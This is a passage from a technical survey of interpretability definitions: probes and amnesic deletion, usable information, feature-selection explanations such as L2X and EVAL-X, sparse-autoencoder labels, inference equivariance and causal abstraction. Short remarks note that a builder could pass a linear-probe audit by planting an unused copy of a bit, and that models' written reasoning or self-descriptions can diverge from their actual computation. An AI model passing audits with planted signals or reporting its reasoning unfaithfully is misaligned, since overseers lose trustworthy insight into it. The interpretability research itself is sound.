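|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0% (11.4%) | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% (13.2%) | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.2% | 93.8% |
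| End of phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A linear probe could easily find where phrases start and end, but deleting this information didn't harm word prediction. Deleting part-of-speech information harmed it much more than deleting random directions did. Elazar and colleagues conclude that high probe accuracy doesn't imply that the model uses the information later. They cite Ravichander and colleagues, who similarly found that models encode linguistic properties even when their task doesn't require them.

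The evidence is uneven, though. For dependency labels, the procedure deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and random deletion was almost as harmful, so we learn little about dependency labels in particular from the drop to 7.1%. When Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back and retrained the last step, accuracy recovered to only 73.8%, so the deletion had removed other information too. They also found almost no correlation between probe accuracy and importance (a rank correlation of 0.09), but they tested only six properties, so this is weak evidence. Phrase boundaries did matter slightly when BERT had to predict hidden words. Deleting information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for deleting random directions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers, in which case the information would be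 unused only at the last step.

The method also removes only what linear probes can find, and a model can use information that they can't. In Model B, the best logistic readout for a is a constant, so the procedure would stop before deleting anything, even though flipping the input a flips the output whenever b = 1. Elazar and colleagues reason that if a probe does no better than chance, the model can't be using the information, but this example shows that the inference can fail for linear probes.

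A negative result is even less reliable if the experimenter deletes a single direction. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues in its subtitle that "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test". In the BERT experiment, Elazar and colleagues needed 7 to 22 rounds of deletion, depending on the property, before new linear probes failed, so deleting only what the first probe found would have left plenty of information for later layers to use. *Refit the Probe* also checks whether the restriction to linear probes matters for Transformers, the usual architecture of language models, and for Mamba, an alternative. In one comparison on the same Transformer layer, a nonlinear probe scored 0.969 and a linear one 0.961. In models with a different kind of training signal, the nonlinear probe found nothing extra. So hidden nonlinear copies are possible in principle but don't appear everywhere.

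Whether information that a model doesn't use should count towards interpretability depends on what the interpretability is for. An engineer who wants to correct a model by editing its internal state needs information that the model uses. Someone who only wants a warning could rely on an unused copy of the information, as long as it stays accurate. That may be risky, since further training could presumably destroy a copy that doesn't affect the output.

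### Probes and reportable information in current language models

Researchers still use these methods on recent models, with controls suited to new confounds. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies probes to the openly available language models LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The experimenters take internal states from a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer, and patch them into the model's processing elsewhere. The probes predict which states will work. Early states work more often than late ones, so a probe could do well from a state's position alone. To rule this out, one control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, so guessing would score 0.5. All 50 probes in the main comparison beat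 this control, by 0.284 on average for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen. This is good evidence that the probes detect more than position, but not that either model uses the same information.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from a different reader, the model's own vocabulary. They want to find the internal states that a model is disposed to put into words, now or later. Let h be the activation at layer ℓ and position t. They measure how a small change in h shifts the final-layer activations at that position and all later ones, and average the result over positions and a thousand prompts:

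J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t.

Multiplying an activation by this matrix and then applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every token (a word or part of a word) in the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues call this the Jacobian lens, and they call the sparse combinations of its directions the J-space. The lens is in effect a linear readout whose weights come from the model's own computation, without labelled data. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 read code with a bug or a page of suspicious search results, the lens showed words at intermediate layers that described the code as buggy or the results as suspicious.

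Information can be present and in use in a language model without being reportable, in the sense of entering the J-space. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) describe several of the relevant experiments in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic invited. The J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variance in any layer. Language models count the characters in a line to help predict where it ends, but this count doesn't enter the J-space unless a task requires it.

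In another experiment, the researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the J-space direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, and it gave the franc as the country's former currency. But when it continued the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Evidently the model has other information about the language that the swap didn't change, and this is enough for ordinary continuation. An experimenter who tested only the continuation would have concluded that the model didn't use the J-space information, and one who tested only the questions would have concluded that it did. A claim that information is used must therefore specify a task, much as a claim that it is usable must specify a family.

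Gurnee and colleagues call their lens an imperfect tool. Apart from some extensions, it covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its results are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. The main experiments use Anthropic's own models, but Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some findings on an open-weight model. Reportable information may also be far from a faithful account of what the model did. Dehaene and colleagues cite earlier work in which a language model's description of how it added two numbers had little to do with its actual method.

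### Who chooses the family

*A Theory of Usable Information* lets whoever applies the measure choose the family of functions, and Xu and colleagues regard explicit assumptions about that family as an advantage. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes usable information as "observer-relative" and as useful for putting many comparisons on a common scale of bits. But scores are comparable only if the family stays the same. Every model scores zero if the family contains only constant predictions, and the scores equal mutual information if it contains every function.

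The choice of reader family also matters in less extreme cases. For Model B and the bit a, logistic readouts extract 0 bits. Another family applies a linear threshold and attaches any fixed confidence to the result. In that family, the rule that is right in three rows out of four, with a stated confidence of 75%, extracts 0.19 bits. Networks with one hidden layer can compute XOR, so they extract the full bit. Few people would have a strong opinion in advance about which of these families is right.

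*Interpretive Efficiency* avoids this dependence through its axioms. One axiom requires that if further processing of one representation can simulate another, the first must score at least as high as the second. The registers of Models A and B are recodings of each other, so the models must get equal scores, even in the version with a secret key. The score is therefore stable under recoding, but it cannot reflect that one version is harder to read.

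If we have to choose a family of functions, the purpose should probably determine the choice. For questions about what a model can do with its own internal state, the natural family is the functions its later layers can compute. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) takes roughly this approach, using the measure to identify what downstream models can exploit in a representation, since a highly nonlinear encoding may have high mutual information but little usable information. For questions about people, the family should resemble what people can compute, and linear probes do so only loosely. A person with a one-line hint can read the variable a from Model B, which no logistic readout does well. Conversely, a linear probe easily computes a weighted sum of thousands of activations, which nobody can do in their head.

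An interested party may also choose the model to suit the family. If a regulator announced that it would audit models with linear probes for the bit a, the builder of Model B could pass by adding the spare copy of a to the register, without changing any of the steps that produce the output.

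## Interpretability as information an explanation conveys

A probe reads a model's internal state directly, but most people who ask about a model get an explanation, such as a list of influential words, a heat map or a sentence. Several definitions therefore measure how much information about the model an explanation gives its recipient. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, separates three qualities of an explanation: whether it reflects the model's computation, whether people find it understandable, and whether it helps them reach their goal. The number of bits an explanation conveys doesn't clearly measure any of these. A recipient can fail to understand a message that is true and carries a lot of information, and whether a definition detects this depends largely on how it describes the recipient.

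### Improving a target model

Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures*, describe the recipient as a "target model" M that already performs some task with expected error e(M). A procedure sends it information I, which turns it into M(I). The procedure is δ-interpretable relative to M if

e(M(I)) ≤ δ · e(M).

A smaller δ is better, and δ = 0.5 means the message at least halves the error. M(I) must belong to the same class of models as M, so a linear model, for example, can use new weights or new input features but not a message about how two features interact.

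The target can be a person but doesn't have to be. Dhurandhar and colleagues point out that human abilities are hard to characterise, whereas anyone can retrain a linear model and measure its error. They compare this approach with the theory of computation, which classifies languages by the kind of machine needed to recognise them. They require an improvement because otherwise any statement would count as an explanation of anything.

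The main example is a model by Chang and Weiner that predicts people's health-care costs from insurance claims. A complex version sorts diagnoses into 264 clusters and has an average error of 96.52% of the mean cost. The target model is a linear model that uses 32 broader groups and has an error of 103.64%. A selection procedure gave the linear model 19 of the 264 clusters as extra inputs, which reduced its error to 95.83%. Since 95.83/103.64 ≈ 0.925, the procedure is 0.925-interpretable relative to the linear model. The linear model's new error is slightly lower than the complex model's, which the definition allows because it compares the target model's error only with its own error before the procedure.

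In another example, the target was an engineer at a semiconductor factory. After reading a list of at most four rules, he traced a fault to certain gas flows, and the share of bad wafers fell from 20% to 19%, so δ = 0.95.

The definition excludes some procedures. One, meant to make a neural network more robust, raised its error and got δ = 1.27. But the scores depend heavily on the target's initial error, because almost any sensible message would help a target that starts badly. For example, a method for choosing typical examples of handwritten digits got δ = 0.24 against a classifier that began with 200 random examples.

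Dhurandhar and colleagues also extend the definition to models. A complex model is δ-interpretable relative to a target if there exists a procedure that derives suitable information from the model. In the two-register example, suppose the target sees a and b but always answers 0, so it is wrong for one input in four. Anyone can query Model A or Model B on all four inputs, without looking at the registers, and tell the target to answer 1 only for (1,1). The target's error then falls to zero, so both models get δ = 0.

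The models differ if the task is to recover a from the register and the target is a logistic readout that starts by predicting one half. For Model A, the message "copy the first stored bit" removes nearly all of the loss. For Model B, no message helps, because no logistic readout beats the starting guess, though a one-line hint is enough for a person. The definition therefore gives no credit to a message that the target can't use, which is a strength. But when the target is a machine, the message may be unintelligible to people. For example, it could be a file of a million better weights that halves a network's error.

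### Selecting the most informative features

A more common kind of explanation shows a person the few input features that mattered most. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, choose these features by mutual information. An explainer ℰ looks at the whole input X and selects a set S of k features. Let X_S be the selected features with their values, and let Y be the output of the model, whether or not it is correct. The best explainer solves

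maximise I(X_S; Y) over ℰ, where S = ℰ(X) has k features.

Chen and colleagues prove that this amounts to choosing, for each input, the k features that minimize the expected number of bits needed to encode the model's output given those features. Nobody can compute the mutual information directly for a realistic model, so their method, L2X, trains two networks together. A selector picks the features, and a predictor predicts the model's output from them, with all other features set to zero. The predictor's average log probability gives a lower bound on the mutual information, up to a constant, and training raises this bound.

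They tested L2X on a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. The reviews average 231 words, and L2X selected ten from each. When the network saw only those ten words, it repeated its original verdict for over 90% of reviews. People who saw the ten words agreed with the network's verdict 84.4% of the time over 500 reviews, compared with 83.3% for people who had the full text. (Reviews whose ten words people judged neutral went into neither class, so the two figures may not be strictly comparable.)

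These explanations were clearly intelligible, but they are weaker evidence about how the network reached its prediction. The selector reads the whole review, so it could in principle compute the prediction first and then pick words that agree with it.

### When the choice of features gives the answer away

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) found an extreme case of this. They trained L2X to select one pixel per image from MNIST, a set of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits. From that pixel, the predictor identified the digit with 96.0% accuracy, compared with 97.8% for a model given the whole image. One pixel's brightness doesn't contain enough information for that accuracy. The selector had classified the image itself and encoded its answer in the pixel's position, using one position for a 3, for example, and another for a 7. Each image has 784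 pixels, more than enough positions to encode ten digits.

The training objective rewards this. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes, a method that trains both networks together and penalises extra features selects at most one feature at its optimum.

We can reproduce the failure with two bits. Suppose the output is a AND b, and an explainer may reveal either a or b. It reveals a when the output is 0 and b when the output is 1. Someone who knows this rule can tell the output from which bit is revealed, so the mutual information is 0.81 bits, the maximum possible. For the input (1, 0), the explanation is "a = 1". This is true, but someone who doesn't know the rule would raise the probability of an output of 1 from a quarter to a half, when the output is 0.

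Jethani and colleagues propose a test called EVAL-X, which trains a separate evaluator on random subsets of the features, keeping each feature with probability one half regardless of the input. The positions of the visible features then reveal nothing about the class, so the evaluator has to learn what their values imply. After training, it predicts the class from the features that the explainer selected. Its accuracy on the single pixels selected by L2X was 11.4%, close to guessing. In the two-bit example, an ideal evaluator would be certain of the output when it saw a = 0 and would assign probability one half when it saw a = 1 or b = 1. Its average loss would be 0.5 bits, so EVAL-X credits the explanation with only 0.31 of the 0.81 bits. An explainer that revealed a zero whenever there was one would be credited with 0.56 bits.

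An earlier test, ROAR, retrains a model on the masked inputs. That doesn't solve this problem, because the new model can learn the same code.

The paper's second remedy, REAL-X, trains the predictor on random subsets of the features, then uses that predictor to train the selector, so the selections can't become a code for the label. On MNIST, its accuracy was 93.8%, and 86.7% under EVAL-X. On chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0% under EVAL-X. Two radiologists ranked four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the selected regions were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, compared with 3.57 for L2X.

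Joint training can also hide a feature that determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. An abnormal value might make a heart scan the best guide to a patient's risk of death, while a normal one might make a chest X-ray more useful. An explainer can select the scan for one patient and the X-ray for another without ever selecting troponin, because the choice already reveals whether troponin is abnormal. In three simulated datasets with such a feature, REAL-X always selected it, while L2X selected it in 24% to 62% of cases.

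EVAL-X detects messages that depend on a private code, but its evaluator is still a neural network. A scatter of pixels could be highly informative to that network but look like mere dots to a person, so the radiologists' rankings provide evidence about human readers that the accuracy figures don't.

### What the recipient already knows

The single pixel would be an excellent explanation for somebody who had the code. Jung and Nardelli's personalised version of the information measure makes this dependence explicit. As the survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021) summarises the approach, it measures the effect of an explanation by the conditional mutual information between explanation and prediction, given the user's background. If E is the explanation, Y the prediction and U the background, the standard formula is

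I(E; Y | U) = H(Y|U) − H(Y|E, U).

In the earlier example, where the output is a AND b, someone who knows neither bit learns 0.31 bits about the output from being told a, and the same from b. Someone who already knows b learns 0.5 bits from a and nothing from b. The best explanation therefore depends on what the user already knows, which seems right, and an explanation that repeats what the user knows scores zero.

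In the survey's own example, people who know linear algebra should get a different explanation from people who don't. Conditional entropy represents this difference badly. The theorems of linear algebra follow from their axioms, so they have probability 1, and learning one removes no uncertainty in Shannon's sense. Similarly, a user whose background includes the input and all the model's parameters has H(Y|U) = 0. Every explanation then conveys zero bits to this user, even if they are completely baffled. The formula works only if U represents less than all the information available to the user, such as the guess they would make unaided. Unlike usable information, it doesn't account for the user's limited reasoning, only for facts they lack.

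### How much masking can reveal

Two popular methods, LIME and KernelSHAP, extract an explanation from a model by hiding random parts of an input, recording how the output changes, and fitting a linear model whose weights become the explanation. The explanations often vary from run to run. In *The Query Channel*, Karakaya and Ercetin (2026) ask whether any method could do better with the same number of queries to the model.

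They treat the explanation as a message that the model sends through a noisy channel. Suppose that k of the d features matter and that every set of k is equally likely. Identifying the right set takes

H(S) = log₂ (number of ways to choose k features from d)

bits. Each query supplies at most C bits, the channel's capacity. With T queries, the explainer needs to gain H(S)/T bits per query. If that rate stays above C as T grows, the probability of recovering the wrong set tends to 1 for every possible method. If it is below C and the outputs are linear in the mask apart from Gaussian noise, an exhaustive search succeeds with probability tending to 1.

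For example, let k = 5 and suppose that each query yields at most 0.1 bits. If the image is divided into 60 segments, there are about 5.5 million possible sets of five, so H(S) is 22.4 bits and the explainer needs at least 224 queries. With 10,000 individual pixels, H(S) is 59.5 bits and the explainer needs at least about 600 queries. In practice the requirement would rise faster, because finer segments also split the relevant region into more pieces. For a fixed number of queries, there is therefore a critical resolution beyond which no reliable explanation is possible.

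Karakaya and Ercetin tested this on simulated black boxes. With 12 features, of which two mattered, exhaustive search began to succeed at about the predicted number of queries. Sparse regression, as in LIME, needed more queries, and ordinary regression, as in KernelSHAP, needed even more. In another test, the black box added up the brightness of the face in a photograph. With 300 queries, the recovered heat map was good when the photograph was divided into well under 150 pieces and useless when it was divided into nearly 300. That test is less convincing because a linear regression with 300 observations runs short of equations at about the same point, and a cleverer method might still have worked.

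The bound covers only recovery of the explanation. Somebody could recover exactly the right five pixels and still not know what they mean. The bound also assumes that the explanation is linear, and when Karakaya and Ercetin added strong interactions between features, errors persisted even without noise. Our example output, a AND b, consists of such an interaction. For the input (1, 1), if 0 replaces each hidden bit, the best linear fit over the four masks gives each bit a weight of one half. Models A and B get this same explanation regardless of the number of queries, because masking reveals only outputs.

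### Labels that fit many features

Researchers who study a model's internal states often use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the model's activations down into features, only a few of which are active at a time. There can be millions of features, so researchers have a language model write a short label for each, then check whether the label predicts when the feature is active. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, objects that a label can pass this check and still fit dozens of other features.

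He measures how well labels tell features apart by the mutual information between a feature F, drawn at random from N, and its label A:

I(F; A) = log₂ N − Σ (n/N) log₂ n,

where the sum runs over the labels and n is the number of features that share each one. Suppose there are eight features, and four labels that cover 4, 2, 1 and 1 of them. Identifying a feature takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. After reading the label, a reader still lacks 2 bits in half of the cases, 1 bit in a quarter and nothing in the rest, or 1.25 bits on average. The labels therefore supply 1.75 of the 3 bits.

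McCann applied this to 722 features that human experts had labelled in two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Different labels | 235 |
| Features that share their label with another | 593 (82.1%) |
| Features labelled "plural nouns" | 101 |
| Information needed to identify a feature | 9.50 bits |
| Information the label supplies | 6.65 bits (70%) |

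The missing 2.85 bits leave a reader with the equivalent of about seven equally likely candidates. The exact figures warrant caution, partly because the paper is a single-author preprint. Its counts for the two models (470 and 277) also add up to 747 rather than 722, and the one duplicate it mentions doesn't explain the gap. The measure assumes that the reader doesn't know which model or layer a feature comes from, though a researcher normally would. Of the 106 labels used more than once, 60 span at least two layers, so knowing the layer would remove some of the ambiguity. Some would remain, since ten features labeled "she" are in the same place. McCann expects machine-written labels to repeat even more often, but he hasn't measured them.

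Serial numbers are perhaps the clearest case of messages that are informative but unintelligible. Giving every feature a serial number would achieve the maximum of 9.50 bits, because each number would identify its feature perfectly, but nobody would learn anything about what the feature does.

McCann's proposed scores avoid it because they include a reader. The first multiplies the usual prediction score by 1/n, which would divide the score of "plural nouns" by 101. The second compares a feature with its closest neighbours. A language model receives the label and two texts, one that activates only the feature and one that activates only a neighbour, and picks the text that fits the label better. A label that suits both features equally would score about 0.5, and so would a serial number. McCann specifies this procedure but doesn't run it. The first score seems too harsh when a model really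 holds several copies of one concept, a possibility he acknowledges.

### Axioms for a score

*Interpretive Efficiency*, from December 2025, takes a more abstract approach. An interpretive channel φ turns an input X into a representation Z = φ(X) that people use to understand the model, and the score is a ratio:

E(φ) = S(φ) / S_ref.

S(φ) measures how useful Z is for a task, for example by I(Z;Y), and S_ref is a reference such as I(X;Y). Five axioms constrain the score, the first of which is that it lies between 0 and 1. A channel that can simulate another scores at least as high. Processing the representation further never raises the score, and an invertible recoding leaves it unchanged. The score also converges as the amount of data grows.

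Here too, an unintelligible message can get the maximum score. With I(X;Y) as the reference, the identity map, which returns the raw input, scores exactly 1. A representation that appends any amount of irrelevant random noise to the input also scores 1, because the noise removes no information about Y, even though a reader may find this version much harder to use.

On small images of digits, the scores fall in the expected order. The raw 64 pixels score 1.00 by construction, a standard compression to 16 numbers scores 0.34, and a random projection to 16 numbers scores 0.31. A simple classifier is right 97.1%, 95.1% and 85.6% of the time on these representations. The standard compression loses two thirds of the estimated information but only two percentage points of accuracy, which the paper attributes to redundancy in the pixels. On artificial wave signals, a representation by frequency scores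 1.141, above the supposed maximum. The paper explains that its estimator gives only a lower bound on mutual information and can underestimate the reference more than the channel.

Another problem with that estimator is that it works one feature at a time. The axioms require Model A and Model B to tie, but for the bit a, the estimator would give Model A the full bit and Model B zero, because Model B's stored bits are informative only together.

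## Interpretability as agreement between a model's reasoning and a user's

An explanation can contain many bits of information about a model without showing whether the model reasons as its user does. Some definitions treat the model and the user as two ways of computing an answer, and count the model as interpretable for that user if the two match. These definitions differ on whether the intermediate steps must match as well as the answers, and on how freely one may translate between the model's terms and the user's.

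### Matching outputs and intermediate results

Pan and Zhang (2021), in *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models*, define interpretability between two systems, A and B, where B is usually a model and A a person. If an observer sees only outputs, B is δ-interpretable by A on an input x when

dist(f_A(x), f_B(x)) < δ,

where dist is a distance suited to the type of output and δ is a small tolerance. If the observer also sees intermediate results, each result that B produces must lie within δ of one that A produces, in the same order. A may have extra steps that B lacks, so the definition is asymmetric. The degree of interpretability, u, is the share of inputs on which the condition holds.

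Suppose a user pictures a and b and then works out "a AND b". The outputs of Models A and B both match this user's on all four inputs, and so do Model A's intermediate results. Model B instead stores (u, b), where u is a XOR b. This equals (a, b) only when b = 0, which is half of the inputs, so Model B's degree is 0.5 when intermediate results are compared. A more thorough user who pictures a and b, works out a XOR b, and then answers would match both models on every input.

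System A is hard to specify in practice. Pan and Zhang concede that nobody can write down how a person recognises a digit. People may see a 4 as an angled stroke with a vertical stroke across it, or as a vertical stroke plus a cross, or they may just recognise it. Pan and Zhang therefore train a network one layer at a time, show a user how each feature responds to sample images, and ask whether it corresponds to a meaningful concept. They freeze the features the user accepts and retrain the rest, with penalties that push them to be sparse and different from the accepted ones. They repeat this until the user has accepted every feature or accepts no more.

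They tried this on images of the digits 1, 4 and 7 in red, green or blue, and the network's five features came to represent the three colours and two directions of line. On ordinary handwritten digits, the method also made a network more robust to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image meant to cause errors. Under one moderately strong attack, its accuracy was 39.2%, compared with 26.5% for an ordinary network and 35.5% for a network with only the sparsity penalty, so most of the gain came from sparsity. The definition also requires the network to combine its features as a person would, but the user judged one feature at a time, which doesn't test this.

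### Inference equivariance

Pan and Zhang compare results directly, so the two systems must express them in the same form. In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero and colleagues remove this restriction with a translation map. Let m be the model, h the user's way of inferring, and τ a map from the model's terms into the user's. The model is interpretable for h via τ if, for every input x,

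h(τ(x)) = τ(m(x)).

A model satisfies what Barbiero and colleagues call inference equivariance if translating the input and having the user infer the answer from it gives the same result as having the model infer the answer and then translating that answer.

In their example, a model receives two unnamed bits about a digit, X₁ and X₂, and returns a bit Y. The translation map assigns "is a one" to X₁, "is red" to X₂ and "is even" to Y.

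| Object | X₁, X₂ | Y | Infer, then translate | Translated input | Translate, then infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | even | not a one, red | even |
| 0 in another colour | 0, 0 | 1 | even | not a one, not red | even |
| 1 in another colour | 1, 0 | 0 | not even | a one, not red | not even |

The two routes agree in every row. If they agreed for only some inputs, the model would be partly interpretable. The condition captures the older idea that a user should be able to predict a model's results, but it also makes the translation explicit. Under this condition, explaining a model through a simpler surrogate has a drawback, because two translations must hold, one between the model and the surrogate and another between the surrogate and the user.

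Inference equivariance has some gaps. It compares only the inputs and outputs of the function m, so if m is the whole model, a user who knows AND satisfies it for both Model A and Model B. The choice of translation also matters, because a map that turned every output into "even" would agree perfectly with a user who always answers "even". A complete check also takes far too long. *Neural Interpretable Reasoning* (2025), an earlier preprint by some of the same researchers, counts 2ⁿ table entries for n yes-or-no variables.

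### Three further symmetries

In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero and colleagues treat "a user can predict the results" as a necessary condition for interpretability. They criticize earlier definitions because an engineer can't tell from this condition alone how to check it efficiently, which translation to use or what internal structure to build. They add one condition for each of these three gaps, and call all four conditions symmetries because each requires something to stay the same under a transformation.

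The condition for affordable checking is information invariance. The model must compress its input X into a summary Z such that

I(Y;Z) = I(Y;X), with H(Z) much smaller than H(X).

Once someone knows Z, the rest of X adds no information about the output Y, so they can check the user's agreement on Z alone. If ten yes-or-no properties summarise a 100-pixel image, the table shrinks from 2¹⁰⁰ rows to 1,024. The 2025 paper has a theorem that a check can take fewer steps than the full table if and only if such a summary and a sound translation both exist. The "only if" part seems too strong, because the proof counts table rows, and someone with formulas for both the model and the user may be able to prove that the two agree without listing any rows.

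Information invariance requires more than the existence of information, because the model must also discard what is irrelevant. A copy of the raw input therefore fails this condition, though it satisfies a purely informational definition. In the two-register example, neither model passes, because each register holds 2 bits, as much as the input. A register that stored only the output would hold 0.81 bits and come closer to passing, but it would not show how the model reached that output. A summary scrambled with a secret key passes whenever the plain one does, because the scrambling is invertible. Whether a user can read the summary depends on the two remaining conditions.

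Concept-closure invariance concerns whether a translation preserves meaning. Barbiero and colleagues define a concept as a set of sentences paired with a set of objects. The objects must be exactly those that satisfy every sentence, and the sentences must be exactly those that are true of every object. Suppose the objects are a red 0, a red 1, a black 0, a black 1 and a red apple, and the sentences are "red", "zero" and "even". "Red" then picks out the red 0, the red 1 and the apple, and no other sentence is true of all three. Adding "zero" leaves only the red 0, and "even" must then be included because it is also true of that object. A translation is sound if it preserves these pairings, so "red" can be translated as the Latin "rubrum" but not as "unum" (one). This condition rules out the map that turns every output into "even".

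Several sound translations may still exist. In the 2025 paper, a model uses the Latin words for "zero" and "one" with their meanings swapped, and a translation that swaps them back satisfies inference equivariance. Barbiero and colleagues therefore want an extra step to align the concepts, in which people label them before training or a probe matches them afterwards. Likewise, a translation that swaps a and b in "a AND b" still agrees with the user on every output, because the order of the bits doesn't matter.

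Structural invariance requires the model's computation to belong to a class of functions that the user can reason with. Barbiero and colleagues imagine a model that computes a probabilistic XOR of two bits, and two people who want to understand it. A student can reason only about weighted sums passed through the logistic function. A researcher can also handle a bend in the line, max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). For bits,

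x₁ XOR x₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 2·max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1),

so the model is interpretable for the researcher but not for the student. (XOR also prevented logistic readouts from extracting a from Model B.)

Barbiero and colleagues use the four conditions to rule out feature attribution (methods that score each input feature's influence), decision trees that work on raw pixels, and networks that combine concepts in arbitrary ways. They treat commonly valued properties such as sparsity and linearity as ways to satisfy the conditions for a particular user, not as part of the definition.

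### The Standard Interpretable Model

*The Standard Interpretable Model*, by Barbiero and colleagues, turns conditions like these into quantities that a computer can minimise. It assumes a user with a fixed vocabulary of concepts and limited computing power, and starts from three premises about what this user needs. Here z is the input, c the concept scores and f the model.

| Premise | Formal condition | Example |
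|---|---|---|
| Model and user mean the same by each concept | Any change to z that raises the user's score for a concept also raises the model's | Enlarging an apple raises "size" for both |
| Predictions depend only on concepts | f stays the same under every change to z that leaves c the same | Turning an apple upside down doesn't affect "round", so the prediction must not change |
| The user can follow how concepts combine | f, as a function of c, stays the same under the transformations that define the user's class | A linear function equals the average of its values at c + δ and c − δ |

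An engineer can add a term to the training objective that penalizes each violation, or choose an architecture that makes violations impossible. Penalties work only approximately, and mainly on inputs like the training data. By contrast, a concept bottleneck model satisfies the second premise for every input, because it first scores the concepts and then predicts from those scores alone.

Barbiero and colleagues used the conditions to test existing models. They coloured a handwritten digit in steadily stronger shades of red and compared how three vision-language models ranked the copies. The models disagreed in most cases, and two of them sometimes changed their answer when the images swapped sides. But the internal states of one of these two, Moondream2, contained enough information to rank the copies perfectly, even though its answers didn't reflect it. The researchers recovered the ranking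 by matching each copy to the most similar image in a series of examples they had sorted by redness.

They also tested whether chains of thought satisfy the second premise. For the language model Qwen2.5, they measured how far the directions that change the prediction lie outside those that change the written reasoning. The score was above 0.8, where 1 is a complete violation, and they conclude that the prediction is largely independent of the reasoning. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the score compares local sensitivities and doesn't show what would happen if someone edited the reasoning. Steerling-8B, a language model built around concepts, came much closer to satisfying the premise. About 500 of its roughly 33,000 human-supervised concepts accounted for nearly all of the sensitivity of its predictions. Barbiero and colleagues admit that this is still too many for a person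 to inspect, and keeping only 16 made the predictions worse.

Restricting a model to concepts usually makes it less accurate, because the concepts may leave out some of the input's information about the answer. Barbiero and colleagues therefore add a residual, a second component that can use everything in the input, and train it so that it can't affect what the concept component learns. They compared small language models trained on children's stories, with 623 concepts and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens. Without a residual, the concept model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, was more than ten times that of an ordinary model. Their design had the lowest perplexity of the four interpretable models and closed most of the gap with the ordinary model. Changing a concept also affected its predictions about twice as much as in a design with an unrestricted residual.

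The paper concludes that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design". The experiment doesn't quite support this. When the residual is on, the prediction can change while every concept score stays the same, which violates the second premise. Switching the residual off satisfies the premise but returns perplexity to about the level of the plain concept model. An engineer can therefore build one system that contains two different models, one accurate and one interpretable.

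### Causal abstraction

None of these conditions tests whether a network follows the same steps as a simpler algorithm. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger et al., 2021) tests this by interfering with the steps. It defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with an equation that gives its value in terms of the others. An intervention replaces some of these equations with fixed values. Both a neural network and a short algorithm are causal models in this sense, so an experimenter can make matching interventions on both and compare the effects.

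The usual test is an interchange intervention. The experimenter runs the network on a source input s and records the value of some internal part V. They then run it on a base input b, but overwrite V with the recorded value and let the later steps continue. They do the same to the algorithm H with the variable W that is supposed to correspond to V. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network N if the outputs agree for every pair of inputs:

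N(b, with V set to V(s)) = H(b, with W set to W(s)) for all b and s.

The survey *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024) describes this as a way to test hypotheses. Researchers propose an algorithm and a matching of variables, and the interventions then support or refute the proposal. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) measures an imperfect match by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions on which the outputs agree.

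The condition can also guide training. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) trains a network to have the internal causal structure of a chosen algorithm. *CAuSE* (2025) applies the idea to classifiers that handle several kinds of input. Its loss is the divergence between two models' output probabilities after the same interchange.

Barbiero and colleagues say that causal abstraction inspired inference equivariance, which needs fewer assumptions. Yet their comparison of methods in *The Standard Interpretable Model* lists causal abstraction as meeting none of the three conditions, on the grounds that it describes part of a network's computation without constraining it. This seems a little unfair, because causal abstraction is a method of analysis, and a network may implement a simple algorithm even if nobody constrained it to, as Model A does.

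### Model B under intervention

Suppose the proposed algorithm is "a AND b", with one variable for each bit. For Model A, the matching is obvious and every interchange gives the right output. For Model B, we need something that can play the part of a. There are four possible base inputs and four possible source inputs, so each candidate faces 16 tests:

| What we match with a in Model B | Tests in which the outputs agree |
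|---|---|
| First stored bit, u | 12 of 16 |
| Second stored bit, b | 10 of 16 |
| A spare copy of a that no later step uses | 12 of 16 |
| a, recovered from both bits by a translation map | 16 of 16 |

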